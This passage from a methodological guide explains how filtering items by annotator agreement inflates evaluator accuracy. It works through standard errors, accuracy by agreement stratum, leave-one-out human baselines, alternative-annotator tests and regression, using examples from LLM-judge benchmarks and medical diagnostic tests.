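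A formula gives nearly the same answer. If k is the kept accuracy, m is the removed accuracy, r is the retained share and N is the number of items, then

standard error ≈ (1 − r) × √( k(1 − k) / (rN) + m(1 − m) / ((1 − r)N) )

In the example this is 0.4 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 600 + 0.725 × 0.275 / 400), or about 1.0 point. The inflation of 7.8 points therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 5.8 to 9.8 points. (The formula treats r as fixed. Letting it vary adds almost nothing here.)

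The 92% and 84.2% scores both include the 600 kept items. Combining their standard errors as if the scores came from different samples is a common mistake, and it gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the difference, which is too large.

About 80% of the uncertainty comes from the 400 removed items. If good labels for those items are expensive, an expert could label only a random 100 of them. The standard error would then rise to about 1.8 points, which is still small enough to show that the inflation is real. Estimates from small data sets are much less certain. Zhang and Su removed only 21 pairs of drama scripts. If their best judge had scored 50% on those pairs, the inflation would be 5.5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 10.

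The same method works for comparing the inflation of two evaluators, as long as each resample uses the same items for both. Pan and colleagues resampled jointly when they compared GPT-5.6 Sol at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The difference in accuracy was −0.2 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 2.8. However, they resampled single questions, and many of their questions share a source. For example, 48 come from only eight research tasks. A confusing task may cause a model to get several questions wrong together, so resampling whole tasks would be safer and would probably give wider intervals.

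Intervals of this kind don't account for the choice of scoring rule, which changed the inflation in the invented gold set from −3.2 to 12.0 points.

### A worked case from medicine

*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021), a study of COVID-19 antibody tests, comes close to following this procedure. In 2020, researchers took blood from a random sample of residents in Tirschenreuth, a German county with many early infections. Einhauser's team selected 856 of the participants and weighted their results to represent all 4,185 with complete data. As the reference, they used a neutralisation assay, a slow laboratory test of how well a person's blood stops a virus from infecting cells. They counted values of 20 or more as positive.

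They then removed all 241 samples with values between 1 and 100, which left 615 clear positives and negatives. They set this range in advance and ran the analysis only once, resisting what they call the temptation to look for a starker example. The table shows sensitivity, the share of positive samples that a test detects, and specificity, the share of negative samples that it correctly identifies as negative.

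| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, borderline samples removed | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, borderline samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| In-house test (IgG antibodies) | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

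Sensitivity rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points, and specificity hardly changed because it was already near 100%. The YHLO test missed 14.7% of the positive samples in the population but only 4.1% of the clear positives. The filtered figures resemble those the developers had reported for their own tests, such as 97.3% sensitivity for YHLO. Early in the pandemic, most of the samples available to developers came from people with symptoms and a positive PCR test, some of them in hospital, so the developers had in effect tested on clear cases.

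Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this inflation. If 8.6% of people are positive, as the study estimates for the county, YHLO's overall accuracy rises only from about 98.2% to 99.2%, because most people are negative and the test already recognised negatives well. A builder whose gold set has one rare label should therefore calculate the inflation for each label separately.

Filtering also made the tests look more alike. The gap between the most and least sensitive of the four shrank from about 12 points to 4, and the two Roche tests swapped ranks, although their difference after filtering is well within the margin of error. In the memory study, filtering might have exaggerated the difference between a good evaluator and a poor one. Here all four tests were close to 100% on the clear samples, so filtering raised the scores of the weaker ones more.

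The comparison works because the antibody results stayed the same and the neutralisation assay alone decided which samples to remove. However, a sample with a value near 20 might fall on the other side of the cutoff if the laboratory measured it again, so some of the tests' extra errors on borderline samples may be errors in the reference labels.

### When the metric changes too

In AI, filtered and unfiltered sets often differ in more than which items they include. Dropping ties, for example, also reduces the number of possible answers. MT-Bench, a test that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows how much this can matter. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. GPT-4 judged the same pairs both by comparing the two answers directly and by scoring each one separately, with the higher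 score winning. The table gives agreement on the first part of each question.

| Who agrees with whom | With ties | Votes | Without ties | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |
| GPT-4 (comparing) and a person | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| GPT-4 (scoring) and a person | 60% | 1,280 | 85% | 739 |
| Two random guessers | 33% | – | 50% | – |

The paper's best-known claim is that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. This claim is based on the columns without ties. When ties are included, GPT-4 still agrees with people roughly as often as they agree with each other, but the rate is no longer above 80%.

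The 19-point difference between 66% and 85% partly reflects how the filter treats ties, so it isn't a simple measure of inflation. The filter dropped a vote if either GPT-4 or the person called a tie. Whenever the person picked a winner and GPT-4 called a tie, GPT-4's failure to choose therefore disappeared from the score. The vote counts imply that the two agreed on about 32% of the 484 dropped votes, but they could agree on those only by both calling a tie, so the 32% isn't ordinary accuracy on difficult items.

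Random agreement rises by 17 points at the same time. Subtracting it leaves GPT-4 33 points above chance with ties and 35 without, so its performance seems almost unchanged. But as a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, GPT-4's score rises from 49% to 70%. Both calculations are reasonable, but neither shows how GPT-4 would have performed if it had faced the same choice in both sets. A builder can measure this by keeping the answer options the same, dropping items only on the basis of human votes, and counting the evaluator's ties on the remaining items as errors.

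Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also grouped the votes without ties, where the number of options is fixed, by which two chatbots had written the answers. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for chatbots with similar win rates to nearly 100% for those with very different ones. This suggests that close comparisons are harder for the judge, but a judge could get some of this increase without reading the answers. If people prefer one chatbot 95% of the time, always choosing that chatbot gives 95% agreement.

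### Raw agreement and kappa

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for chance. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared kappa with raw agreement for 21 LLM judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than kappa for every judge, with an average gap of 38.6 points. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511. The average gap was smaller on JudgeBench (23.7 points) and RewardBench (10.2 points).

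The researchers attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but on MT-Bench this probably explains only about half of it. Their raw agreement of 84.9% excludes items that people called ties. If the two remaining labels were equally common, that agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, well above the reported 0.511. With ties as a third equally common label, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67% agreement, very close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties included. The reported kappa therefore appears to include ties. If so, about 17 of the 34 points come from including ties and the rest from the correction for chance.

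Kappa also doesn't remove the inflation from a consensus filter. If the two labels in the invented gold set are equally common, the evaluator has a kappa of 0.84 on the kept items and 0.68 on the full pool. The gap of 0.16 is twice the inflation in accuracy because kappa here rescales accuracies between 50% and 100% to values between 0 and 1. Kappa helps when a filter changes the chance level, but a change in the label mix can also create a difference in kappa. If 90% of the kept items had the same label and the evaluator used the labels in the same proportions, its 92% accuracy would give a kappa of only 0.56. A builder who reports kappa should therefore report the mix of labels before and after filtering.

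### When the mix of items changes

Filters change more than the mix of labels. Yu and colleagues tested whether language models assign responsibility and blame as people do. Two psychology experts rated how responsible or blameworthy each person in a story was, using four levels from "no" to "high". They chose the same level 86.8% of the time, and the researchers kept only the questions on which they agreed. Since 7,639 questions remained, the filter must have removed about 1,160 of roughly 8,800, or 13%. Filtering therefore can't have inflated measured accuracy by more than about 13 points, but it could have changed what the benchmark measures.

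Some of the stories are short scenarios built from templates, and others retell posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers included the Reddit stories because they are more ambiguous, so a rule that requires agreement might remove more of them. It might also remove more ratings in the middle of the scale, since another expert can differ from a "medium" rating by one level in either direction. Both changes would raise the measured accuracy of a model that rates only extreme cases well.

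The filter could also affect the benchmark's other measure. For the template scenarios, the researchers compare the model's ranking of the people in each scenario by responsibility or blame with the experts' ranking. One scenario involves a general, a platoon leader and a soldier. If the experts disagree about the soldier and the filter removes that question, only two people are left to rank, and a model that doesn't rank them equally can only get the order completely right or completely wrong.

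To check for such changes, a builder can count the items in each group before and after filtering. Relevant groups include the source, topic, language and label. If the proportions have changed, the next step is to calculate accuracy within each group. Suppose half of the invented gold set is about mathematics and half about writing style, and that people agree more often about mathematics:

| Topic | Items | Items kept | Accuracy on kept items | Accuracy on all items |
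|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 500 | 400 | 95% | 92.0% |
| Style | 500 | 200 | 86% | 76.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 92% | 84.2% |

If the filter had kept the same number of items on each topic, and accuracy on each topic's kept items had stayed the same, the overall kept accuracy would have been 90.5%. The change in topic mix therefore accounts for 1.5 of the 7.8 points of inflation, and the other 6.3 come from the filter removing harder items within each topic. The overall figure is also misleading for anyone who works in only one of these fields, because the inflation is 3 points for mathematics and 9.6 for style.

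### Better labels or easier items

A builder may report that filtering improved the labels and treat this as evidence that the test is sound. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) gives detailed figures of this kind. Its method creates labelled pairs without human annotators. An AI agent handles the same customer-service problem twice, with secret instructions to be friendlier, clearer or better at solving the problem in one conversation than in the other. That conversation gets the label "better". Two small language models then check each pair, and the method drops the pair if either model disagrees with its label.

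Six people, in two panels of three, judged 150 unfiltered pairs. The majority agreed with the constructed label on 73.3% of them. On the 104 pairs that the filter kept, the majority agreed with the label 84.6% of the time.

This 11-point rise compares constructed labels with human votes, so it measures the quality of the labels, not how accurately any evaluator judges the pairs. The filter also removed almost as many good labels as bad ones, since the human majority had agreed with the label on 22 of the 46 removed pairs. The second model did worse, as people had agreed with the label on eight of the ten pairs it removed.

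The direct way to measure how much the filter inflates accuracy is to run evaluators on the rejected pairs too. Chang and colleagues tested 25 models on the final 1,000 pairs but report no scores on the 673 that the filter rejected, so the inflation is unknown. They think the filter did not make the test easier, because the annotators' average confidence barely changed, from 1.49 to 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 2. But by their own estimate, the sample was too small to detect a difference of less than about 0.20 between kept and removed pairs, and a pair that people find easy can still be hard for a model.

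The filter changed the mix of qualities. The sample of 150 pairs had 50 for each quality, and the filter kept 42 for friendliness, 36 for problem-solving and 26 for clarity. On the final data set, the 25 models averaged 79.5% on friendliness, 67.9% on problem-solving and 62.0% on clarity, so the filter removed the most pairs from the quality on which the models were least accurate. At those accuracies, the change in mix alone would raise the average score by about 1.3 points.

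The team mostly corrected this by generating new conversations whenever the filter rejected a pair, up to two more times. In the final data set the three qualities are almost equally common, and the effect of the mix falls to about 0.3 points. But each replacement also had to pass the filter. If a task usually produces ambiguous pairs, any pair it contributes will be one of its rare clear ones, so the pairs for each quality may still be easier than those an evaluator would normally see.

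Checks on labels can also be filtered. Pan and colleagues asked two reviewers to check 100 questions and reported that 98.8% of the reviewers' judgments agreed with the labels. This figure excludes 28 of the 200 judgments, in which a reviewer had no clear preference. With those included, the labels match 170 of 200 judgments, or 85%. Excluding unclear cases is a sensible way to look for wrong labels, but the 85% figure is a better indication of how often the questions have an answer that people can recognise.

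### When the evaluator's own answers decide what stays

The inflation identity applies to any filter, but the result is hard to interpret if the filter depends on the answers of the evaluator being tested. This happened in MT-Bench, where the filter removed GPT-4's ties. The effect is clearer in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. Three judges assessed the same sample of about 3,000 votes.

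| Judge | Agreement with people, ties included | Ties excluded | Votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

GPT-4 leads Claude by 11 points with ties included, but by only 3 without them. The human ties are essentially the same for all three judges, so the differences in the last column come from the judges themselves. The researchers counted a judge's verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. Excluding ties therefore removed many of the weaker judges' unreliable verdicts and meant that each judge was scored on a different set of votes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues describe this more favorably, noting that the other models also do well when they give a definite answer.

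The Tasteful Agent benchmark used a filter that pushes scores in the opposite direction. Pan and colleagues searched records of AI agents working on software and research tasks for points where two attempts diverged or where an agent switched approaches. A model has to say which option turned out better without seeing what happened next. To remove questions with obvious answers, they showed four judge models only the two options, without the task or the agent's earlier work, and discarded a question if all four chose correctly. They then showed the judges the complete record and kept a question only if all four agreed with its label.

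For software questions based on separate attempts, filtering reduced 562 proposed questions to 124. The table shows how the judges did when they saw only the options.

| Judge | Accuracy on proposed questions | Accuracy on released questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 63.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.7% | 55.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.0% | 59.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 34.7% |

The inflation is negative for all four models, from about −22 to −41 points. At least one of the four got each released question wrong, so their average on the released set could not exceed 75%, whatever their ability. Llama 4 Maverick seems to do worse than a coin flip on these questions, but because of this selection, its score doesn't mean it has bad judgment. Given the complete record, the same four models score 100% on the same 124 questions, again because the filter removed every question that any of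 them got wrong with that record.

Neither figure is a useful measure of the judges' accuracy. The filter removed questions that a model can answer from the wording alone, as the researchers intended, and they excluded these four judges from the 14 models they later tested. The tested models may still share weaknesses with the judges. If so, they will also miss the questions that the judges missed, and they will score lower on the filtered set than on the proposed questions.

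A filter's effect on its own judges' scores also depends on the task they do afterwards. In *PADMÉ*, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Lightning 3.5 checked the pairs, and both had approved every label in the final data set. When they later scored each conversation separately, gpt-oss-120b agreed with 80.5% of the labels and Nemotron with only 62.4%. Nemotron gave both conversations the same score in 28.6% of the pairs, which counted as an error. Serving as filters didn't guarantee these models high scores, but it makes their scores difficult to compare with those of the other 23 models.

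People's scores can have the same problem. Builders often report human accuracy beside the evaluator's, using the annotators whose votes produced the labels. In the invented gold set, a randomly chosen annotator matches the majority label on 89% of all items but on 100% of the unanimous ones. The evaluator therefore appears to be 8 points worse than people on the filtered set but only about 5 points worse on the full pool. Even the 89% is too high, since each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority. A fair human baseline needs annotators who had no part in labeling or filtering the items. Similarly, if a model helped filter the items, the builder should reapply the filter without that model's votes before testing it.

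## Reporting accuracy by level of annotator agreement

A single inflation figure applies to only one filter. If a builder instead reports accuracy for each stratum, meaning each group of items with the same or similar level of agreement, readers can see where the evaluator goes wrong and calculate the inflation for any filter based on votes.

### Building the strata

For the invented gold set, the table looks like this:

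| Vote | Items | Share of pool | Evaluator accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 600 | 60% | 92% | 89.6% to 93.9% |
| 4–1 | 250 | 25% | 80% | 74.6% to 84.5% |
| 3–2 | 150 | 15% | 60% | 52.0% to 67.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 84.2% | 81.8% to 86.3% |

Readers can use the shares to recompute the full-pool accuracy from the rows. The intervals use the Wilson method, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when a stratum is small or the accuracy is close to 100%. Each row should also have a human baseline, which is calculated separately, as explained below. The accuracies measure agreement with the majority label, so part of the fall from 92% to 60% may come from wrong labels.

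Five votes on a yes/no question can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so each split can have its own row. Three votes give only two rows, 3–0 and 2–1. If there are three or more possible answers, 3–2 and 3–1–1 votes both have 60% agreement, but a builder with enough items can report them separately. With dozens of votes per item, each row has to cover a band of agreement levels, such as 60% to 80%. The builder should fix the boundaries before seeing any accuracies, because moving them afterwards can hide low accuracy at some agreement levels.

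In some data sets, the number of votes varies by item. A 2–1 vote and a 20–10 vote both give an agreement level of 67%, but the second is much better evidence that people really disagree. Drawing the same number of votes at random from every item makes the strata comparable, though it discards the extra votes.

At 80% accuracy, a stratum needs about 60 items for an interval of plus or minus 10 points, and about 250 for plus or minus 5. At 60% accuracy, it needs about 90 and 370 items respectively. The most disputed items are often the scarcest, so a builder may have to merge neighbouring strata or collect more disputed items. A builder who collects more should still report each stratum's share of the original pool.

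### How few votes blur the strata

Agreement among five annotators is only an estimate of how a larger population would vote. Suppose 80% of that population would choose the same label for an item. Three annotators drawn at random would be unanimous with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%. The item would therefore be placed in the "clear" stratum more often than not, even though one person in five would dispute its label. Five annotators would be unanimous 33% of the time.

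| Possible annotators who would choose the label | 3 annotators unanimous | 5 annotators unanimous | 10 annotators unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 60% | 28% | 9% | 1% |

This mixing makes the strata look more alike than they are. In a different pool, for example, everyone would agree on 500 items, and 80% of people would agree on each of the other 500, the contested items. The evaluator gives the more popular label on 95% of the uncontested items and 70% of the contested ones, or 82.5% overall. A perfect filter would keep only the uncontested items and inflate measured accuracy by 12.5 points. A unanimity filter with five annotators also keeps about 164 contested items, which reduces the inflation to 6.3 points. With three annotators, it keeps about 260, and the inflation is only about 4 points.

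The measured inflation can be small because the builder collected too few votes to find the disputed items. Results from a data set with three votes per item therefore aren't directly comparable with results from one with five.

Very large panels have the opposite problem, because one rater's slip is enough to break unanimity. DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, has 100 to 150 votes per conversation and no unanimous items. For panels of that size, the agreement threshold has to be set below unanimity.

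### Accuracy by stratum on real data

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides several data sets by agreement level. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, human annotators and a model judge decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each of these data sets has about 10,000 pairs, with five human labels per pair. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model. It answered 20 times per pair, and the researchers used its most common answer. They took the prompts from earlier work without tuning them, so the results don't show how well the model could have done.

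They also studied DICES and QAGS, which has three labels per item and tests whether summaries are factually consistent with their sources. Llama 3 70B was the judge for both. The table gives its agreement with the human majority, with each stratum's share of the items in brackets.

| Data set | All items | Highest agreement | Middle | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched split) | 82% | 89% (58%) | 78% (25%) | 61% (16%) |
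| SNLI | 76% | 80% (55%) | 76% (28%) | 61% (15%) |
| QAGS | 87% | 94% (65.6%) | – | 74% (34.4%) |
| DICES | 39% | 34% (22.6%) | 39% (48.6%) | 43% (28.9%) |

The highest stratum contains only unanimous items, except in DICES, where it starts at 80% agreement.

The MNLI strata are consistent with the published overall accuracy of 82%. Multiplying each share by its accuracy gives 0.58 × 89% + 0.25 × 78% + 0.16 × 61%, or 80.9%. The rounded shares add up to only 99%, so dividing by 0.99 corrects the total to 81.7%, which rounds to 82%. A unanimity filter would inflate accuracy by about 7 points on MNLI, 4 on SNLI and 7 on QAGS.

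On DICES, keeping only conversations with at least 80% agreement would lower the judge's score from 39% to 34%, so the inflation is negative. Annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", so random guessing would score about 33%. Elangovan and colleagues say the result needs much deeper investigation. The judge and the annotators may have applied different standards for what counts as unsafe, in which case clearer human agreement wouldn't raise the judge's score.

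Ratings on a scale can produce a similar reversal. When three experts rated the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5, they agreed most on very good and very bad ones. Mistral Large 2, as the judge, never gave a 1 and almost never a 5, although the experts' median rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.35 on the unanimous items and 0.55 on items where all three experts gave different ratings. But its rank correlation with the experts, which ignores whether the judge uses the ends of the scale, was slightly higher on the unanimous items (0.62 against 0.57). A builder who uses rating scales should therefore report more than one measure for each stratum, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend.

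Reporting accuracy by agreement level also makes data sets easier to compare. The Llama judge matched the majority on 97% of 60 chatbot replies that people had rated as understandable or not, 10 percentage points more than on QAGS. But people were unanimous on almost all the chatbot replies and on only two thirds of the QAGS items. On unanimous items alone, the difference was 3 points.

### How a small stratum can reverse

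Elangovan and colleagues also divided votes from MT-Bench. They used only comparisons with at least three human votes, which left few items for each pair of chatbots. The counts below, derived from their percentages, show how often GPT-4 matched the human majority.

| Chatbots compared | Unanimous items | Items with 60% to 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | 22 of 26 (85%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
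| Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 | 8 of 14 (57%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 10 of 11 (91%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| All three pairs | 40 of 51 (78%) | 39 of 59 (66%) |

In the middle pair, GPT-4 was more accurate on disputed comparisons (16 out of 21) than on clear ones (8 out of 14), but the samples are too small to establish a real difference. The 95% intervals run from about 55% to 89% for the disputed comparisons and from about 33% to 79% for the clear ones. Even if GPT-4's true accuracy were 80% on clear comparisons and 65% on disputed ones, samples of this size would put them in the wrong order about one time in seven, so one reversal among three pairs of chatbots isn't surprising.

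Claude 3 Sonnet showed the same reversal on this pair, with 6 of 14 correct on unanimous items and 14 of 21 on disputed ones. This only weakly confirms the reversal because both judges saw the same 14 unanimous items. A few odd comparisons could have misled both, or the two models could share a real blind spot.

Pooling the three pairs restores the expected order, and GPT-4 is 12 points more accurate on the unanimous items. But the interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 29 points. A builder with cells this small should publish the counts and not draw conclusions about individual pairs.

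### A human baseline that leaves one person out

An accuracy of 60% on 3–2 items is no worse than the annotators' average, because only three of the five annotators match the majority label on each of these items. Over the whole invented gold set, annotators average 89%, about 5 points above the evaluator, but this figure is too high because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. The effect is largest on 3–2 items, where removing any one of the three majority votes leaves a 2–2 tie.

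A fairer method is to leave out one annotator, use the majority label of the other four, and score both the omitted annotator and the evaluator against it. Repeating this for every annotator on all 1,000 items gives 5,000 comparisons. When the other four are tied, the omitted annotator and the evaluator each get half a point.

| Vote of the other four | Share of comparisons | Left-out person matches | Evaluator matches |
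|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 65% | 92.3% | 91.1% |
| 3–1 | 26% | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| 2–2 | 9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| All | 100% | 84.5% | 83.3% |

The evaluator now trails people by about 1 point instead of 5, and the gap is similar in the first two rows.

The rows have to group items by the votes of the other four people. If they used all five votes, the left-out person's vote would help determine the row in which it is scored. That person would always score 100% on 5–0 items, because a disagreeing vote would have moved the item to another row, and only 30% on 3–2 items, against 54% for the evaluator.

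Leaving out an annotator also makes the labels less reliable, since four votes decide them instead of five. Comparisons between the evaluator and people should use these labels, while the main accuracy column can keep the full majority.

### Why disputed items can make a judge look as good as people

The main argument of Elangovan and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that filtering flatters evaluators. They say that disputed items can make a judge look as good as people, and that its weaknesses become visible on unanimous items. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha. On the matched split of MNLI, the results for Claude 3 Sonnet were:

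| Items | People with each other | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unanimous | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 80% agreement | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Below 80% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge appears to agree with people slightly better than people agree with each other, but on unanimous items it falls well short of human agreement. The researchers found the same pattern with Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 8B when they varied the proportion of unanimous items in samples from the other MNLI split.

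In a simulation, two imaginary people label a set of yes/no items, and a third labeller answers at random. When the two people disagree on an item, their agreement is zero, but the random labeller always matches one of them. The random labeller matches each person half the time, whatever share s of the items the two people agree on. It therefore appears to beat the people when s is below 50%, and falls far behind them when s is 90%.

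The random labeller is equally bad on every item, so a consensus filter does not inflate its accuracy and changes only the comparison with humans. With a real judge, the filter can exaggerate both the judge's accuracy and how far it is behind people. On MNLI, a unanimity filter raises the judge's accuracy from 82% to 89%, and raises the rate at which annotators match their own majority from 88% to 100%. This inflates the judge's score by 7 points and increases its apparent shortfall against people from about 6 points to 11.

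Part of that shortfall comes from the way the items were sorted. The five annotators score 100% on unanimous items by definition, but a sixth probably wouldn't. The published shares allow a rough leave-one-out check. When four MNLI annotators agree, the fifth agrees with them about 92% of the time, because there are 290 cases from 5–0 items, where the fifth agrees, for every 25 from 4–1 items, where the fifth disagrees. The judge matches the four about 88% of the time. On SNLI, the fifth annotator matches the four about 91% of the time and the judge about 80%. The shortfall therefore falls from 11 points to roughly 4 on MNLI, and from 20 to roughly 11 on SNLI. The judge is still worse than people where the other annotators agree, as Elangovan and colleagues argue, but the gap is much smaller than in their tables.

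The table is also weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, that the judge beats people on disputed items. Its first column compares single people with each other, while its second compares the judge with a majority, which is more stable than one person's label. On the items with 80% agreement, a person matches the majority 80% of the time and the judge matches it 78% of the time.

Unanimous items are still the best place to look for a judge's systematic mistakes. In one SNLI pair, three women in dress suits walk by a building, and all five annotators accepted that three women are travelling by foot. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly answered that the description didn't give enough information to tell. A judge that repeats the same mistake can look reliable if the builder measures only consistency, so Claude 3 Sonnet's self-agreement of 0.96 on MNLI doesn't show that its answers were correct.

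For questions of taste, where a majority label may mean little, the researchers suggest comparing the distributions of human and judge ratings. They group items with the same majority or median rating into bins and pool the human ratings and the judge's ratings separately within each bin. They then calculate how far apart the two distributions are in each bin and average over the bins. This method needs only a few votes per item, but pooling can hide cases where the judge gave the right mix of ratings to the wrong items, so they also recommend reporting results by stratum.

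### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a formal test. It works like this for labels:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the left-out person.
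2. Count how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

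The test needs at least three annotators, and the researchers suggest 50 to 100 items. They set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more.

A model can pass the alternative annotator test with low accuracy. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o passed on a task about how two words are related, where it matched the majority on only 38% of items, but failed on MT-Bench, where it matched 68%. The word task had 16 possible labels, and its crowd workers agreed only a third of the time, while the experts who annotated MT-Bench agreed on about two thirds of items.

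Suppose three annotators answer a yes/no question and split 2–1. If the test leaves out the dissenter, the remaining two disagree with that person, so the model wins or ties. If it leaves out one of the other two, the remaining votes are split and every answer ties. The model can't lose on a disputed item, so all its losses come from unanimous ones. The researchers also prove that the best possible model always predicts the majority vote. Such a model would do at least as well as every annotator on every item, even if the majority were wrong.

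*From Directions to Regions* (2026), for example, used the test to check whether a language model could label parts of another model's internal workings. Three people had a mean kappa of only 0.29 with each other on 58 items. The labelling model had a mean kappa of 0.44 with them and beat all three. This is good evidence that the model was at least as consistent with the group as its members were, but weak evidence that the labels were right. A breakdown by agreement level would show how the model did when the people agreed.

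He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, test whether a model can blend into a group of human annotators. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the group, then replace each person in turn with the model and calculate it again. The model passes if alpha rises or falls by no more than a set margin. Their model passed on film ratings from MovieLens but not on PolitiFact, a fact-checking data set. A model can fail this test by making the group agree much more. That makes sense for someone who wants to preserve the variety of human opinion, but not for someone who wants accurate labels.

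Both tests require the same people to label every item, but in crowdsourced data sets they often don't. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human votes for each and replaces one of them with the model's answer. The model passes if these mixed panels agree almost as well as the all-human ones. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by up to 10%, so if the all-human panels have an alpha of 0.6, the mixed panels' alpha may be up to 0.04 lower.

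Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. About 100 items were often enough. One data set consisted of photographs with known contents, so the results could be checked against true labels. On that data set, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

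Because the margin grows with human disagreement, a model that answers at random can pass if people hardly agree. In simulations this happened only when the human alpha was below 0.1, and the team recommends using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. This threshold protects against useless models, but a judge can still pass on a mix of items while making mistakes on the clear ones, so a builder who reports a pass should also report accuracy for each level of annotator agreement.

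### Regression instead of strata

Strata become small when a builder also separates the results by topic, language or length. Five topics and three vote splits make 15 cells, some probably as small as those in MT-Bench. Regression instead uses all the items at once to estimate how the chance of a correct verdict changes with agreement, holding the other factors constant.

Medical researchers have used this approach for spectrum bias. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analysed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. The reference was colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if it found anything abnormal. In simple subgroup tables, the smear detected 95% of cases among women who tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of cervical cancer, but only 64% among those who tested negative. It detected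 93% of cases in referral clinics and 70% in routine screening. Its specificity also seemed to depend on smoking, education and whether the women were of European origin.

Elie and Coste then fitted logistic regressions, which model the odds of a result. They included disease status, the women's characteristics and interaction terms, which allow a characteristic to affect women with and without the disease differently. HPV status, age and the type of clinic still mattered. Smoking, education and origin had no independent effect, so their apparent effects came from their links with the other factors. The subgroup tables alone could have led doctors to think the test worked differently for smokers.

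For an evaluator, the outcome is whether its verdict is correct, and the simplest model is

log(odds of a correct verdict) = b₀ + b₁ × (votes for the majority label − 3)

In the invented gold set, the evaluator's odds of being correct are 1.5 to 1 on 3–2 items, 4 to 1 on 4–1 items and 11.5 to 1 on 5–0 items. The fitted b₁ is 1.02, so each extra vote for the majority multiplies the odds by about 2.8 (95% interval 2.2 to 3.5). The model predicts accuracies of 59.7%, 80.4% and 91.9%, very close to the observed 60%, 80% and 92%.

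With only three strata, all of them large, the regression adds little. Its interval for accuracy on 3–2 items is 52% to 67%, about the same as in the table. It is more useful when items have many different vote splits, as in DICES, or when the builder adds other factors. Suppose, as before, that half the items are about mathematics and half about style. The evaluator scores 95% on unanimous mathematics items and 80% on disputed ones, and 86% and 70% on the corresponding style items. A regression can estimate the effect of disagreement within each topic, so that a difference between topics isn't mistaken for an effect of disagreement.

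An interaction term would show whether annotator disagreement lowers the odds of a correct verdict more in one topic than in the other. Here the odds fall by a factor of 4.8 in mathematics and 2.6 in style, but that difference is within sampling error even with 1,000 items. Elie and Coste warn that interaction tests have low power, so a non-significant result isn't proof that the effect is the same everywhere.

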